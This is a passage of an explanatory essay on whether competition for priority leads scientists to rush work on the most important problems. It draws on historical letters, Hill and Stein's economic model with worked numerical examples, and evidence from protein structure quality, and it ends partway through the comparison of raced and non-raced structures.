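# Whether Competitive Pressure Lowers Research Quality on High-Stakes Problems

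## The claim and the terms it uses

Competition between researchers may harm quality most on the problems that matter most. The argument, which comes from the economics and sociology of science, is that important problems attract the most rivals, who hurry and take less care because the first to publish gets more of the credit. The most important problems therefore end up with the most careless results. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) turned this argument into a formal model in *Race to the Bottom* and tested it on a public archive of protein structures.

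Suppose two laboratories are each trying to determine the shape of a protein that a virus uses to enter human cells. Drug designers want that shape, so a good answer could make a career. By June one laboratory has a usable model, which another three months of experiments would make considerably more accurate. It would take the three months if it had no competitor, but it has heard rumours about the other laboratory, so it publishes in June. Meanwhile, a different group is working on a protein from an obscure soil bacterium. Nobody else is studying that protein, so the group takes its three months, and its model ends up more accurate than the model of the protein that medicine needs.

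### Why the credit goes to whoever is first

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1957 that scientists earn credit at least partly by disclosing a finding before anyone else does. Credit then brings grants, promotion and prizes. *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 policy brief by Hill and Stein for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives the usual name for crediting whoever discloses first, the priority rule, and describes some of the quarrels it has caused. When Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought over who had discovered HIV, two national governments had to step in to settle the dispute.

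Charles Darwin encountered the drawbacks of such a rule while he was classifying barnacles. Zoologists permanently attached the first describer's name to each species. In a letter to the botanist J. D. Hooker of 6 October 1848, Darwin called this custom "a direct premium to hasty work, to naming instead of describing". He took the complaint to Hugh Edwin Strickland, a zoologist who had helped draw up the rules of naming. In a letter of 29 January 1849, he told Strickland that every genus of barnacle had half a dozen names and that he could not find one careful description of any species in any genus.

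In his reply of 31 January 1849, Strickland thought the charge highly probable. The phrase that Hill and Stein credit to Darwin, "a premium on hasty & careless work", is Strickland's restatement of it. He still defended the rule that the oldest name takes precedence, and he wanted the describer's name kept as a guide to the date. He argued that the date of a first description is a fact, while the best description is a matter of opinion, and somebody will publish a better one in twenty years. Rewarding the best work would have required a judge whom every zoologist accepted.

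Darwin was not persuaded that naming deserved any credit. In another letter that February, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he wrote that he had found no "rage to merely name" in mineralogy, because mineralogists could earn merit only by doing the work ably. He offered no counts to support the comparison. His complaint also covers only part of the modern claim. The "species-mongers" he disliked rushed to describe as many species as they could, important or not, and he did not suggest that the most interesting barnacles were described worst.

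### Terms

In a priority race, two or more teams work on the same problem at once, and the first to publish gets more credit. A team is scooped when a rival publishes first.

Competitive pressure means the threat a researcher or firm perceives that a rival will finish first or take the reward. The definition is based on perception because laboratories often cannot see each other's progress. A team may rush to beat a rival who gave up last year, or take its time while a group it has never heard of is a week from publishing. Counting rivals after the fact therefore gives only a rough measure of the pressure that teams felt.

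Potential is how important people expect a problem to be before anyone has solved it. Importance judged in hindsight is the wrong measure because teams choose problems based on that expectation, and because a brilliant solution can make a minor problem look major.

Quality of execution is how accurately and carefully a team does the work, regardless of the subject's importance. Citation counts cannot separate quality from importance, since a paper may be cited for its topic or its author's fame. For example, a careless paper on a cancer gene can easily receive more citations than a rigorous study of moss.

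Maturation time is how long a team works on a project before it discloses the result. A team can shorten it by working longer hours and doing everything it would have done otherwise, or by stopping with work left undone. Only stopping early lowers quality, so a shorter maturation time does not by itself show that quality fell.

Low quality in this sense differs from fraud, where the author knows the report is false, and from honest error, where someone takes proper care and still gets it wrong. A low-quality result may contain nothing false. The team reports truthfully what it did, but it did less than it could have. A 2017 editorial in *eLife*, which the SIEPR brief quotes, describes the typical case, in which researchers published "before doing all the necessary controls" because they feared being scooped. The line between low quality and honest error is not perfectly sharp, because haste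 makes honest mistakes more likely. A mistake that another month of checking would have caught counts as low quality. Hill and Stein also mention secrecy and the sabotage of competitors as possible harms of competition, but their subject is rushed work.

### Rivals for credit, for jobs and for customers

The claim in its original form is about competition to be first to solve a particular problem, where a rival's success directly reduces what a team can gain from its own answer. People who worry about competition in research often fail to distinguish this kind from others.

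Scientists can compete for posts and grants without working on the same problem. Two biologists who want the same professorship may study unrelated proteins, and each may hurry because the hiring committee will count papers. The SIEPR brief treats this as a separate worry. Not all of the harm it describes comes from rushing, since scientists also spend more time writing proposals and less time thinking, reading and doing research as grants become more selective. This pressure affects work on dull problems as well as exciting ones, so a decline in care across a whole field would not show that important problems suffer more.

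Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrasted scientists, who add to public knowledge, with technologists, who seek the income a discovery can bring its private owners. A firm competing for customers can come second and still win the market if buyers can see that its product is better. If they cannot, the reward may go to whoever sells first or passes an inspection first. An AI developer may be rewarded in this way when its model passes a safety evaluation, a test meant to show whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously.

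Patents involve both kinds of competition, because a firm that wants customers must first win the race to file. The legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette compared patent races with races in science in 2021, when she reviewed an early draft of Hill and Stein's paper for the online journal Jotwell. Some scholars fear that rewarding the first to file leads inventors to file sooner, with less refined inventions.

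### The argument in steps

1. Important problems attract more rivals.
2. The threat of a rival makes people stop earlier.
3. Stopping earlier lowers quality.
4. The shortfall is neither seen and punished nor cheaply repaired.

Therefore important problems get worse work than they should.

Premises 1 to 3 concern behaviour. If they hold, competition makes the work on an important problem worse than the same teams would have done without rivals, and it lowers quality more on important problems than on minor ones. The results on important problems could still be better overall, because such problems may also attract more capable teams and larger budgets, and those advantages could outweigh the haste. The slogan that the most important problems get the most careless work is therefore a stronger claim than the conclusion above.

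Hill and Stein judge what a team "should" do by the preferences of an imaginary planner who cares only about knowledge, not about who produces it. This planner would also sometimes want a team to hurry, because in an epidemic a rough structure in June may be worth more than a fine one in September. But if a rival publishes an equally good result a week earlier, the team loses credit, which matters a great deal to the team and not at all to the planner, since the world still has the result. The team rushes to avoid that loss, so it stops work sooner than the planner would like.

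How much the rushing matters depends on premise 4. If readers noticed weak work and withheld credit for it, teams would have a reason to slow down. And if someone could fix the work cheaply, the planner might be glad to have the rough version early.

### The case for competition

A race can be a sensible way to pay people. Hill and Stein point to the economic theory of tournaments, citing Lazear and Rosen (1981) and Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983). In a tournament, pay depends on rank, with a large prize for the winner and a smaller one for the runner-up. Extra work raises a contestant's chance of winning the larger prize, so a wider gap between the prizes encourages more effort. Whoever awards the prizes only needs to know who came first and doesn't have to monitor anyone's work.

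The standard economic account of the priority rule is Dasgupta and David's *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). According to AcaWiki's summary, two of its starting points are that outsiders can monitor research only at great cost and that researchers can keep their findings secret. The priority rule helps with both problems, because a university can reward a dated publication without having followed the experiments, and a scientist who wants the credit has to publish. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the rule as an incentive scheme for disclosure.

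The incentive encourages researchers to share their findings more than the material behind them. Hill and Stein note that Dasgupta and David themselves gave structural biology as an example of a field where researchers deliberately delayed sharing their experimental data. Most journals did not require structural biologists to deposit their data at publication until 1999.

Rivalry also brings answers sooner. When several teams work on a problem independently, the public gets the result as soon as the fastest one finishes, and one team's failure does not stop the others. The drawback is duplicated work, because a team that finishes second might have been the first to solve a different problem.

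According to AcaWiki's account, Dasgupta and David conceded that the priority rule gives weight to who makes a discovery, which does not matter to society. But they thought that strong norms among people who deal with each other repeatedly resolve many of the inefficiencies, and they warned that even minor changes to the system could have bad unintended effects. Their caution does not contradict the four premises. Defenders and critics of competition agree that rivals speed each other up, but they disagree about how much of the speed comes from working harder and how much from leaving work undone.

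### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be false if experts graded problems for potential in advance and the promising ones attracted no more teams than the less promising ones. That could happen if researchers avoid crowded problems because a one-in-five chance at a large prize is worth no more to them than a small, certain one. A field can also keep rivals out by custom. Ouellette writes in Jotwell that in the early days of structural biology, a team that had started on a protein could expect others to leave it alone, until the field grew too large to enforce the norm.

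If teams that feared a rival let their projects mature just as long as teams that feared none, that would be evidence against premise 2. There are two reasons to expect fear of rivals to have only a weak effect. An important problem raises the reward for getting the answer right as well as the reward for getting it first, and losing a race may do less harm than scientists suppose. Stein (2021) found that scooped teams in structural biology were 2.5 percent less likely to publish, were 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and received 20 percent fewer citations. These losses are real but far from winner-take-all. However, researchers act on the loss they expect, and the SIEPR brief reports that they perceive a large gap in credit between the first team and the second. A good test of premise 2 would therefore record what researchers believed about their rivals, or vary that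 belief at random.

Premise 3 would be wrong if rivals saved time only by cutting idle weeks or working late, and their results were as accurate as anyone's. A correlation between a problem's potential and poor quality would be weak evidence that racing lowers quality, because important problems may also be harder and so produce rougher results with or without a race. A better test compares racing teams with teams that work on similar problems but care little about publishing first. If both do equally rough work on the important problems, haste is probably not the cause.

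Premise 4 can fail in two ways. One is that readers spot hasty work and its authors suffer for it. Strickland wanted this to happen in zoology, through a committee that would rank the works in which naturalists described new species, so that authors in the lowest class would face public disgrace. This would work only if the committee could tell a good description from a bad one. Where nobody can grade the work even years later, a lack of complaints is not evidence that the work was careful.

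Early release also does little harm, and may do good, when later teams can easily improve the work. Ouellette's example is an ornithologist who releases an incomplete dataset of bird species, which a later team can continue. Hill and Stein say protein structures are different because improving one nearly always takes an entirely new experiment.

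## Why fear of being beaten leads researchers to stop early

Svante Pääbo, the geneticist who led the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome, complained that scientists are punished for being thorough. A team that runs every analysis its paper needs gives its rivals time to publish first. Even if its paper is better, the team then appears to be "mopping up the details after someone who made the real breakthrough". Hill and Stein quote this passage in presenting their model of how long a scientist in that position should keep working before publishing.

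The model has two identical scientists who may be working on the same problem. Neither can see how far the other has got. Each wants as much credit as possible and decides how long to work before publishing.

### The decision to stop

Let m be the maturation time in years and Q(m) the quality of the work after that time. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the project's potential that the team has achieved. It rises with m, but each month adds less than the month before. The value of the finished project is its potential, P, times its quality, or P × Q(m).

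A scientist with no rival faces a simple trade-off, because more time improves her work but delays her reward. She discounts future credit at a rate r. If r is 0.05, credit that is a year away is worth about 5 percent less to her than credit today. Her payoff is e^(−rm) × P × Q(m), and it is highest when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r

Q′(m) is how fast quality is rising, so the left side is the growth rate of quality. She keeps working while quality is growing by more than 5 percent a year and publishes when its growth slows to that rate.

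Now suppose that a rival succeeds in starting the same project with probability g. The scientist does not know when the rival began, and she thinks that any date within Δ years of her own start, before or after, is equally likely. The winner's credit is a share θ₁ of the project's value, and the runner-up's is a smaller share θ₂. If the rival never starts, she wins. If the rival does start and both work for the same length of time, each has an even chance. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 1 − g/2, and the share of credit she can expect is

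(1 − g/2)θ₁ + (g/2)θ₂

Extra time puts some of this credit at risk. If Δ is one year, working a month longer than the rival lowers her chance of beating a rival who is really there by about four percentage points. In general, each extra year of work would lower her chance of winning by g/2Δ, and losing costs her the gap between θ₁ and θ₂. Dividing that expected loss by the credit she can expect gives a percentage loss, which she can compare with the percentage gain in quality. She stops when the gain no longer covers both the delay and the risk:

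Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + (g/2Δ)(θ₁ − θ₂) / [(1 − g/2)θ₁ + (g/2)θ₂]

Everything after r represents the fear of being scooped as an extra discount rate. Because quality grows more slowly over time, a higher total on the right makes researchers stop earlier. The fear is greater when a rival is more likely (high g), when the two probably started close together (small Δ), and when the winner gets much more credit than the runner-up. It disappears if no rival can enter or if both finishers get equal credit.

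Hill and Stein prove that when both scientists follow this rule, neither can gain by changing only her own timetable, and that no other pair of fixed timetables has this property. The proof requires Δ to be large enough. If the two were sure to have started almost together, the race would push both to publish almost immediately, and a scientist would do better to take her time and hope that the rival had never started.

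Each scientist's haste also makes the other hurry. If one expects her rival to publish sooner, she moves her own date forward, but by less than the rival did, so the time each spends before publishing settles above zero. Because both hurry equally, each has the same chance of publishing first as if both had taken their time.

A project's potential does not directly affect when a researcher should stop working on it, because it raises the rewards for good work and for being first in the same proportion. Higher potential leads researchers to rush only if it makes them more likely to have a rival.

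### A worked example

These illustrative numbers do not come from Hill and Stein. Suppose Q = 1 − e^(−m), so that a team achieves 63 percent of a project's potential after one year, 86 percent after two and 95 percent after three. Set r = 0.05, Δ = 1 and θ₁ = 1.

| Chance of a rival (g) | Runner-up's credit (θ₂) | Years of work (m) | Quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
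| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

A fifty-fifty chance of a rival shortens the project by more than a year, even though the runner-up keeps half the credit. When a rival is almost certain and the loser gets nothing, the scientist publishes after about nine months, having achieved little more than half of the project's potential. Her fear of being scooped then has the same effect as an extra discount rate of 82 percent a year, so her ordinary discount rate of 5 percent has little effect on when she publishes.

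The scientists also lose from this. In the case with g = 0.9 and θ₂ = 0.5, each could expect about 17 percent more credit, after discounting, if both agreed to work for three years. But if one kept to the agreement, the other could gain by publishing a little earlier.

Extra work improves quality less near the end of a project than near the beginning. The first row of the table has over a year more work than the second, but quality is only 0.11 higher. In a field where most of the quality comes early, racing could therefore shorten projects considerably without much harm. Hill and Stein also assume that quality comes from steady work. They note that if it depends on a lucky breakthrough, a shorter project isn't necessarily worse.

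### Why important problems draw more rivals

So far the chance of a rival has been fixed. In the full model, each scientist first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. For a structural biologist this mostly means time and money spent trying to grow a usable crystal of the protein, which often fails. Investing an amount I gives her a probability g(I) of success, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. She invests until one more dollar would bring in only a dollar's worth of expected credit:

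g′(I) × e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [θ₁ − (g/2)(θ₁ − θ₂)] = 1

The bracketed term is shorthand for the share of credit she can expect. Potential matters here because the reward rises with the importance of the protein, but the cost of growing a crystal does not.

Hill and Stein prove by contradiction that problems with higher potential attract more entry. If an important problem attracted no more investment than a minor one, a scientist working on it would face no greater threat of a rival. She could then work at least as long and do at least as well, on a problem worth more. Investing in it would be more worthwhile, so scientists would invest more, which contradicts the assumption. Important problems must therefore attract more investment, which makes a rival more likely and leads both scientists to stop sooner.

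The size of the effect depends on how much investment raises the chance of starting a project. To continue the illustration, suppose that this chance rises with the square root of investment and that the runner-up gets half the credit. A problem with about 2.2 times the potential of another then has a 0.9 chance of attracting a rival instead of 0.5, and the quality of the work is 0.75 instead of 0.84. The more important result is still worth about twice as much because of its higher potential, but its quality is below the 0.95 that the same scientist would have achieved without competition.

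The argument holds only if scientists agree on which problems are important before anyone has solved them. Hill and Stein think this is realistic for proteins, where researchers know roughly which structures remain unsolved. It is less realistic where the aim is to find a new question, since scientists who disagree about what is promising will work on different problems.

The two scientists in the model are also equally able, so the model leaves out another possible effect of crowding. In *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study of computing researchers, one participant worried that large numbers of people without the right expertise were entering his area. Their work could lower average quality even if nobody rushed.

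### Earlier models of races

Economists had been modelling races for decades, mostly for patents. Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980) treated a breakthrough as a random event that a firm can make more likely by spending more. Their races are memoryless, meaning that past spending does not affect the chance of success today. If each firm were rolling dice to get a six, more money would buy more dice, but a firm that had been rolling for five years would be no closer to a six than one that had just started.

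In such a race, nobody has a rough answer and must decide whether to improve it, so competition can waste money but cannot make the winning invention worse. Hill and Stein cite Loury for the possibility that too many researchers enter a promising area because each ignores how much her entry reduces the others' chances. Hill and Stein keep one feature of these models, that nobody can see who is ahead, so a scientist never relaxes because she is winning or gives up because she is losing.

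In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) let researchers choose when to stop working on an idea, a choice the patent models left out. Ideas in their model improve with time, but a researcher who waits risks losing the whole reward to a rival. This explains why a researcher with rivals stops early. The model does not explain why more rivals would work on the most important problems, because researchers do not choose whether to enter. Hill and Stein added the choice to enter. They also let the runner-up keep some of the credit, which makes the pressure milder than in a winner-take-all race.

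### Cutting the sample instead of the schedule

Competition can have the same effect even if scientists don't calculate any of this. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates a population of scientists who differ in how large a sample they collect for each study. A larger sample gives a study more statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but it takes longer to collect, so a rival has more time to publish first. In the simulation, each new generation tends to copy the methods of the most successful scientists in the last one, so small samples spread when the scientists who use them do well.

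Tiokhin described the results in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* Rewarding priority led the simulated scientists towards smaller, less reliable studies, and stronger competition made this worse. The team then tried three reforms:

- Scoop protection, under which journals still publish a finding after a rival has reported it, reduced the incentive to run small studies.
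- Higher start-up costs for each study, such as a requirement to register the plan in advance, also improved quality. A fixed cost per study is a heavier burden for someone who runs many small studies than for someone who runs a few large ones.
- Larger rewards for negative results lowered quality. A small study often misses a real effect, and if journals pay well for finding nothing, missing it becomes a cheap way to earn a publication.

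The result on negative findings depends on the assumption that readers reward publications regardless of their statistical power. If journals accepted negative results only from studies large enough to be informative, the incentive would be different. Tiokhin attributes the harm to a lack of controls on research quality.

One reviewer found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The objection has some force, and it also applies to Hill and Stein's model. If speed brings credit and care takes time, a scientist who wants credit will take less care. The models identify which conditions this conclusion needs and which changes would weaken it, but they cannot show how large the effect is. Hill and Stein tested their model against protein structures, and Tiokhin and Derex ran a laboratory experiment on a similar idea in *Competition for novelty reduces information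 sampling in a research game* (2019).

### Changing the reward for being first

The most direct remedy is to give runners-up more credit. In the worked example with g = 0.9, raising the runner-up's credit from nothing to half the winner's restores about half of the lost quality, and equal credit would restore all of it.

Scientists may overestimate both how much they lose by being beaten and how likely it is to happen. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, compared teams that had independently solved the same protein structure and found that the winning paper got 56 percent of the pair's citations and the losing paper 44 percent. They asked structural biologists how many citations a scooped paper would get if the winner received 100. The average guess was 41, which implies a split of 71 to 29. The biologists also put the chance of being scooped between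 submission and publication at 27 percent, while records from the protein structure archive suggested 3 percent, or 8 percent for projects most like the one described in the survey.

In the model, scientists act on the gap they expect. Suppose again that g = 0.9 and that citations are a fair measure of credit. A scientist who expects 41 citations to the winner's 100 works for 1.2 years and reaches a quality of 0.71. One who expects the 79 that the data imply works for 2.0 years and reaches 0.87. If these figures are roughly right, telling scientists the actual gap would help and cost very little. But the survey may exaggerate their pessimism, because it described a paper beaten by one in *Science*, a harsher case than most. Scientists may also count as scoops some overlaps that the archive does not record.

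Journals can raise the runner-up's share by agreeing to publish scooped work, as *eLife* and the PLOS journals have done. Hill and Stein's citation data suggest that this addresses the main source of the citation penalty, which was publication in a less prominent journal. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4 percent. Leading journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper whose authors had been scooped before submitting it. The length of the protection also matters, because papers released within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost half.

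None of these studies measured whether scientists slowed down after a journal adopted scoop protection. Hill and Stein's brief on the subject gives the journals' reasons for the policy but no results. Tiokhin, quoted in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, called scoop protection helpful but "no panacea". Even with no penalty for coming second, a scientist who gains from every publication may prefer many small studies to one large one.

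A larger share for the runner-up also makes a crowded problem more attractive to enter, so more teams may duplicate each other's work. Cutting the winner's share instead would avoid that, but it would reduce the reward for starting, and some problems might go unsolved. Hill and Stein therefore warn that a smaller premium for priority does not necessarily leave society better off.

#### Ending the race early

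Another approach is to remove the rival once a team has started, setting g to zero. Hill and Stein point out that a second team is useful while nobody knows whether anyone can grow the crystal. In their model, once one team has a crystal, the rest is steady work that a second team cannot help with, so the best policy is to let the first team finish without competition.

Structural biologists used to have a similar custom of leaving a protein to the team that had started on it. In the 1970s, a published crystal was the signal to stay away. The custom depends on the team with the crystal finishing the work. If that team is slow or incompetent, a ban on rivals could leave everyone waiting for a poor result.

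#### Claiming credit before the work is done

Scientists can also try to secure credit before they finish. Some of the computing researchers in *Everyone Else Does It* posted preprints, which are papers released before peer review, to make a dated claim to an idea. If readers accept the date as proof of priority, the researchers can keep improving the work without fear of being beaten. But researchers may then race to post preprints. *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021) cites research by Taubert, who found that authors accept a higher risk of errors to establish priority early on a preprint server. In a survey of structural biologists by Hill and Stein, however, 80 percent said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication.

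*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes a model by Boyer in which researchers who might lose the race to a major finding sometimes publish intermediate results to get what credit they can. This could spread useful knowledge sooner, or it could split one careful paper into several thin ones.

#### Review before the results are known

Some journals review a study's question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and promise to publish the results whatever they are. If the promise holds even after a rival publishes, it gives the runner-up more credit, as scoop protection does. The review also means each project takes more work to start. In Hill and Stein's model, this leads fewer researchers to enter, so a rival is less likely. Early review might also improve quality directly, since reviewers can insist on a larger sample while there is still time to collect one.

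Tiokhin's simulation found a benefit from higher start-up costs, which is its closest evidence for advance review. That is a reason to try it, but it does not show how real scientists would respond. They might spend less time on the data to make up for the time spent on the plan. They would also still want to be first to have a plan accepted, so some of the racing could move to that stage.

### When haste is right

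Hill and Stein give their imaginary planner the same discount rate as the scientists, so she uses the same stopping rule as a scientist with no rival. In the worked example, both would publish after three years, and stopping any sooner would be too early by the planner's standard.

That conclusion depends on scientists and society being equally impatient, which may not be true in an emergency. Suppose that people are dying of a new disease and that an answer loses nearly 40 percent of its value to the public with each year of delay (a discount rate of 0.5). The planner in the example would then want the result after 1.1 years, at a quality of 0.67. Scientists who still discounted their own credit at 0.05 would take three years without a rival. With a 90 percent chance of a rival and half credit for the runner-up, they would take 1.4 years, so competition would bring their timing much closer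 to what the public needs.

The same race would be harmful if the scientists already felt as much urgency as the public did, because they would then publish after 0.8 years, sooner than the planner would like. Whether competition helps in a crisis therefore depends on how much urgency researchers would feel without it, which we can't determine from Hill and Stein's formula.

The value of an early result also depends on whether someone later has to redo the work. Hill and Stein imagine a biologist who could produce a good protein structure in a year but rushes out a rougher one in six months. Another team that wants the good structure must then spend a full year on a new experiment, so getting it takes eighteen months of work in total instead of twelve. Having the rough structure in the meantime may justify the extra work if other researchers urgently need it, but for most proteins nobody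 does.

An astronomer interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) admitted that pressure had sometimes made his group publish when another observation or two would have significantly improved the results. But he also repeated the view that a scientist whose papers provoke arguments half the time is doing the right thing. Early papers can give other people something to test, though this defence works best where readers can tell that a result is provisional and can check it easily.

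### Scientists who want more than credit

The scientists in Hill and Stein's model care only about recognition, but many real scientists also enjoy solving the puzzle and want the answer to be right. One astronomer in *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* said he would take his name off a paper if his collaborators compromised its quality, and a doctoral student had published nothing in his first year because he wanted to be thorough.

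The model can include such people by assuming that good work brings a scientist satisfaction whether or not she is first. This adds the same amount to θ₁ and θ₂, so the gap between them stays the same, but it is a smaller part of what she values. In the harshest case in the table, g = 0.9 and the runner-up gets no credit. If the satisfaction of doing the work well is worth as much to her as all the winner's credit, she works for 1.4 years instead of 0.8, and quality rises from 0.54 to 0.75. Quality is still some way short of 0.95 because being first still matters to her. A love of good work therefore weakens the pressure but doesn't remove it, unless the satisfaction is very large compared with the credit.

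Even a scientist who cares little for credit may not control when to publish. Another doctoral student in the same study wanted to publish only when she was happy with the paper's quality, but felt pressure from her supervisor to publish faster.

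## Evidence from protein structures

Hill and Stein tested their model in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field suited the test because its projects are comparable, and an outsider can see which teams worked on the same problem at the same time and how important that problem looked beforehand. It also has grades for the accuracy of finished work, which few fields have.

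A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a typical project tries to find the shape of one known protein. Most teams use X-ray crystallography. They first grow crystals of the protein, which takes a lot of trial and error. They then take the crystals to a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays, and record the pattern of spots that the scattered X-rays form. Finally, they build a computer model of the atoms, calculate the pattern it would produce, and adjust the model until the calculated pattern matches the recorded one well enough. This last stage, called refinement, takes an experienced crystallographer hours to weeks. A team in a hurry can save time by settling for a mediocre crystal or by stopping refinement early.

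Journals require authors to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven entries and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Each entry includes the dates when the team collected its X-ray data and deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein measured maturation time as the time between these dates. This measure leaves out the work of growing the crystal, which is often the slowest part, so they treat their results on speed more cautiously than their results on quality.

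The dates also show which teams were racing for priority. The archive keeps a deposit secret until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper appears. If another team deposits the same protein, or a very similar one, during that period, the two must have been working at the same time without seeing each other's results. This method finds only races that both teams finished, so it misses those in which one team gave up.

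### How the archive grades a structure

Hill and Stein used three of the archive's quality measures. One is resolution, the finest detail that the X-ray data can show. Crystallographers measure it in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and smaller numbers are better. They can make out individual atoms below 1.5 ångströms, but above 4 the positions of individual atoms in the model are meaningless.

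R-free measures how well a protein model fits data that the team did not use to build it. The team sets aside about a tenth of its measurements for this check and fits the model to the rest. A perfect fit scores 0, and a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63. Without this check, a team could keep adjusting its model until it matched the errors in the data as well as the protein.

Ramachandran outliers are places in a model where the protein's backbone bends at an angle rarely found in real proteins. A few of these bends are real, but most are mistakes.

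Authors cannot inflate these scores, because the archive's software calculates or checks them. In 2014 the archive ran the same checks on all its older structures. Hill and Stein put the three measures on a common scale and combined them into one quality index, measured in standard deviations. The index cannot fully separate a team's care from a protein's difficulty, since a careful team may still get a blurry result from a difficult protein.

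### Estimating importance in advance

To estimate potential, Hill and Stein predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure's paper in its first three years, using only facts known before anyone had solved the structure. They started with over 4,000 such facts, including the type of molecule, the organism it came from, the gene that encodes it, and the number of earlier papers about it. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the ones that helped predict citations.

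The model's predictors mostly make sense. According to Hill and Stein's appendix, a human protein ranked about 7 percentile points higher in citations than an otherwise similar protein from most other organisms. Every five earlier papers added about one point, and a protein of unknown function ranked nearly 17 points lower. The predictions explained 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. Much of the rest presumably reflects factors that a measure of potential should exclude, such as the authors' fame and writing skill.

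The archive held 128,876 structures solved by crystallography between 1971 and 2018. Hill and Stein kept a structure only if it was the only one reported in its paper and the first solved for its protein, since a team repeating known work is not racing to be first. They also dropped membrane proteins, which are exceptionally hard to crystallise. This left 20,434 structures, of which 4,219 came from structural genomics groups, the publicly funded teams that care little about publishing first. The main results come from the other 16,215, which university and company laboratories deposited.

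### Faster and rougher work on important proteins

Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential structures had been in a priority race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher among the high-potential structures. Teams working on high-potential structures were also slightly larger.

Laboratories finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a difference of roughly 0.3 ångströms in resolution. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a structure 0.7 standard deviations below average is worse than about three quarters of all structures.

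If important proteins attracted abler teams or larger budgets, those advantages did not make up for the difference in quality. The results therefore fit even the slogan that the most important problems get the worst work as a description, but it is harder to establish whether competition was the cause.

The pattern may instead arise because careless scientists are drawn to glamorous proteins. Hill and Stein tested this by comparing each lead researcher's important projects with the same person's less important ones. The difference in quality shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear. The difference in speed also shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The choice of projects by careless scientists may therefore explain part of the pattern, and the evidence that individual researchers rush their important projects is weaker than the evidence that they do them less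 well.

Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Large proteins are generally harder than small ones, so Hill and Stein adjusted for molecular weight and numbers of atoms and amino acids. These measures predicted quality well, and adding them tripled the share of variation the analysis explained. But the effect of potential fell by only about a tenth, because important proteins were not noticeably larger than others.

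The structural biologists Brown and Ramaswamy, in *Quality of Protein Crystal Structures* (2007), found that structures in top general-interest journals tended to be worse than those in less prominent specialist journals. The reasons they suggested included competition and the possibility that reviewers for general journals are less able to judge a structure. Differences in how strictly journals judge structures can account for only part of the link between potential and quality, because Hill and Stein found that about 70 percent of it remained among papers in the same journal.

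### Teams with less reason to race

None of these checks rules out difficulties that size does not reveal, such as floppiness that keeps a protein from forming good crystals. Hill and Stein therefore turned to the structural genomics groups, which aimed to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible so that later structures would be easier to solve. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If competition lowered quality, the quality of their structures should have fallen less than that of other laboratories' structures as potential rose.

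Structural genomics groups and other laboratories produced work of similar quality on low-potential proteins. Quality was lower on high-potential proteins, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and by more than twice as much in the other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between these two declines, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

| Structures compared | How much lower quality is at high potential (standard deviations) |
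|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 0.67 |
| Same laboratories, adjusted for protein size | 0.61 |
| Same laboratories, within each lead researcher's projects | 0.49 |
| Same laboratories, within each journal | 0.48 |
| Structural genomics groups | 0.26 |
| Extra fall in laboratories compared with structural genomics groups | 0.39 |

The timing is also consistent with this. Structural genomics groups spent nearly two months longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while other laboratories spent less time on them, a difference of over four months between the two responses. However, structural genomics groups were more than a year faster on average, whatever the protein. Hill and Stein attribute this partly to these groups often depositing a structure without writing a paper. The recorded time therefore includes a good deal of writing, so a shorter time does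 not always mean less work on the structure.

Quality fell with potential even in groups that supposedly did not race, which is awkward for the argument. Hill and Stein offer two explanations. These groups may have felt some competitive pressure, since they published a fifth of their structures. In that case, subtracting their results removes part of the real effect of competition, and 0.4 is too low. Or important proteins may be harder in some way that the size measures miss, and then 0.4 is about right. The groups spent extra time on important proteins, which suggests that those proteins are harder. Either way, Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative lower bound.

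That is too confident, because it assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential at the same rate for both kinds of team. Structural genomics groups chose different proteins, which were smaller on average, and listed about eight authors per structure, compared with fewer than five at other laboratories. If university laboratories took on difficult but important proteins that the structural genomics groups passed over, some of the 0.4 also reflects difficulty. Adjusting for protein size barely changed the estimate, which is reassuring, but size is only one kind of difficulty.

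### Structures that were in a race

The most direct test compares structures that were in a priority race with structures that were not. Teams in a race finished about five months sooner. The quality of their structures was only 0.018 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028, so the difference could easily be zero. Taken at face value, this means the racing teams saved time without doing worse work.

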